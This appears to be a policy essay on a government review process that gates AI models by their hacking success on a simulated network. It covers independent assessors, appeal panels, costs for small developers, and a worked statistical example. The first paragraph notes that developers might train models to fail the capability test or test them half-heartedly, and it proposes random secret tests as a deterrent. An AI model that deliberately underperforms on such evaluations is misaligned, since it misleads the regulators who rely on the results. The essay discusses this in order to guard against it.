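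The comparison with encryption products is imperfect because a manufacturer knows its product's key length from the design, while a developer has to test a model to learn how well it can hack. A public capability screen therefore needs a public test, such as a simulated network that anyone can download. Any model that took over the network in at least 3 of 10 runs would need a review. Some developers would train their models to fail the test or would test them half-heartedly. The agency could deter this by running its secret tests on a random sample of models below the threshold and publishing how many capable models the public test had missed.

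### Who sets the standard and who applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the order the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the technical expertise and the access to catch the NSA's errors. Noisy scores make the problem worse, because an agency that sees a model score 4 out of 10 before deciding how to interpret the threshold can reach whichever answer it prefers.

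The Federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services for federal use.

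This would make assessors independent of developers but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. An assessor that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. Fixed terms would help, as would requiring the agency to explain in writing any decision that goes against the assessor's findings.

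CAISSI is a civilian alternative with experience of these tests, but its informal reporting line to the White House weakens its independence, and its acting director also runs its parent institute, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre could still run tests under rules someone else sets, but it would be a poor choice to hear appeals against decisions the White House had helped make.

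The Federation concedes that another assessor takes time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Time is the harder problem in a 30-day review. If the NSA tested for 20 days and the assessor then needed 15, the review would overrun by five. They could test in parallel, as the US and UK institutes could. The assessor could also do its most useful work between reviews, without making any developer wait, by running the benchmark on older models with known abilities and reporting whether the threshold separates strong models from weak ones.

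If the government can separate only two bodies, they should be the one that decides and the one that hears appeals. When one body both sets the standard and runs the test, writing down the threshold beforehand already limits what it can do. A developer has no similar protection when its appeal goes back to the official who ruled against it.

### Who can afford to wait

Legion learned of the June suspension when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a project. Rothrock says the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and gave customers no way to ask for their access back. He also says the capability in question was still available in a competing model, GPT-5.5. He claims only that outsiders cannot tell whether the decision was arbitrary. He is now considering whether to take engineers off product work to build a fallback in case of another suspension.

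Tom Chavez, an investor who has founded several technology companies, argues in a sworn statement (*Declaration of Tom Chavez*, 2026) that secret rules favour established firms. He says new companies don't have government-relations departments and can't compete for places on a list whose criteria they can't see. His own companies coped with strict privacy laws because they could read them. Some existed because of such laws, since published rules create customers who need help following them.

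Both declarations support one side of a lawsuit, and both men run businesses that build on other companies' models. Their argument applies at least as strongly to a small company that develops its own. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft of the framework, but a new developer would have had to guess what was in it and whether its model was worth submitting.

Published rules would not make the process equal, because a large company can still afford more retests, longer delays and better lawyers. Suppose a company has 25 employees who cost an average of $200,000 a year each, and its only product is under review. A retest of 200 runs costs about $34,000 in computing at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in the UK institute's tests. A 30-day delay costs about $410,000 in salaries while the company has nothing to sell. Two lawyers working full time for three weeks at $600 an hour cost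 $144,000.

By this estimate, the delay costs more than twice as much as the lawyers and the retest combined. A large developer might lose far more revenue in the same month, but it could keep selling its older models. It could also keep an appeal going for a year, while the small company might accept a bad decision in the second week because it is running out of money. A firm deadline is therefore worth more to a small developer than a free lawyer, although it needs some help with both the delay and the legal fees.

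The government could pay for one retest of each version for developers below a revenue limit. The $500 million limit in the state laws, which counts affiliates' revenue, would be suitable. One funded retest is enough, because unlimited free attempts would help bad models pass by luck. Officials could also publish every answer they give a company about the rules, with the company's secrets removed, so that a start-up could read what a large developer learned at a meeting in Washington.

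### Four in ten, from notice to appeal

As an example of a complete procedure, suppose a government agency now runs the gate and the developer with 4 successes in 10 runs is a small company. The agency has published four possible outcomes, and which one applies depends on the 95% interval for the model's success rate on one simulated network.

| Where the interval lies | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 30% | Release to the public |
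| Entirely below 50%, but not entirely below 30% | Public release with conditions, such as monitoring and identity checks |
| Includes 50% | Release to vetted users only |
| Entirely above 50% | Restriction, if the agency can name a legal power |

The 30-day period starts when the developer hands over the final version in working order. On the same day, the agency sends a notice that gives the table's rules, the type of test, the deadline and the name of the appeal panel, but does not describe the network.

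The model breaks into the network in 4 of 10 runs, and on day 8 the agency sends its reasons. It gives the score and the interval, about 12% to 74%, and says that the result is consistent with both a model it should restrict and one it should release. It adds that every run used the same network, so the score may not apply to other networks. According to the table, the model would go to vetted users only. The agency instead uses its one permitted delay to gather more evidence and offers a retest at its own expense.

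The retest has 200 new runs, and its result replaces the first one. It takes ten days with 20 copies of the network and a day for each run. The larger sample protects the public as well as the developer. A model's interval falls entirely below 50% only if it succeeds in 85 runs or fewer. A model with a true success rate of 50% would do so about 2% of the time, compared with the 38% chance of a lucky pass under the old rule. A model with a true rate of 40% would do so about four times in five.

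This model succeeds in 92 of the 200 runs. The interval is about 39% to 53%, which includes 50%, so on day 20 the agency limits the model to vetted users. The developer may not see the logs, because they would reveal the network's design. Instead, the developer chooses a security-cleared specialist from a list, and the government pays her to read the logs. She finds that 20 of the 92 successes relied on a password that the testers had left in a file by mistake.

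The developer appeals on day 22. The panel has three members from outside the agency, including an engineer from one of the research centres, and has until day 30 to rule. It must decide whether the testers made a mistake and whether the published rule was meant to cover careless companies. Staff in real companies also leave passwords in files, and finding them is part of a hacker's skill. If the rule was meant to cover such companies, the 20 successes should count and the agency's decision should stand.

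The agency's notice had described the test as an attack on a well-defended network. The panel therefore orders 20 replacement runs without the file, which take one more day. The model succeeds in 8 of them, bringing the total to 80 successes in 200 runs. Replacing the runs that found the password is fair if they were otherwise typical. The interval is now about 33% to 47%, below 50%, and on day 27 the panel allows public release with conditions.

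If the agency had not decided by day 30, and the developer had not caused the delay, the model would have gone to vetted users by default. If the panel had upheld the agency's decision, the developer could have trained a safer version and started a new review, but it couldn't have asked for a third test of the original.

The agency adds the case to its public record. The entry lists a cyber review, a duration of 27 days, and a change from limited release to public release with conditions, made after an appeal because of a fault in the test. It contains nothing that would help an attacker. After 20 or 30 such entries, Congress could see how often the panel overturns the agency and whether small developers win as often as large ones.
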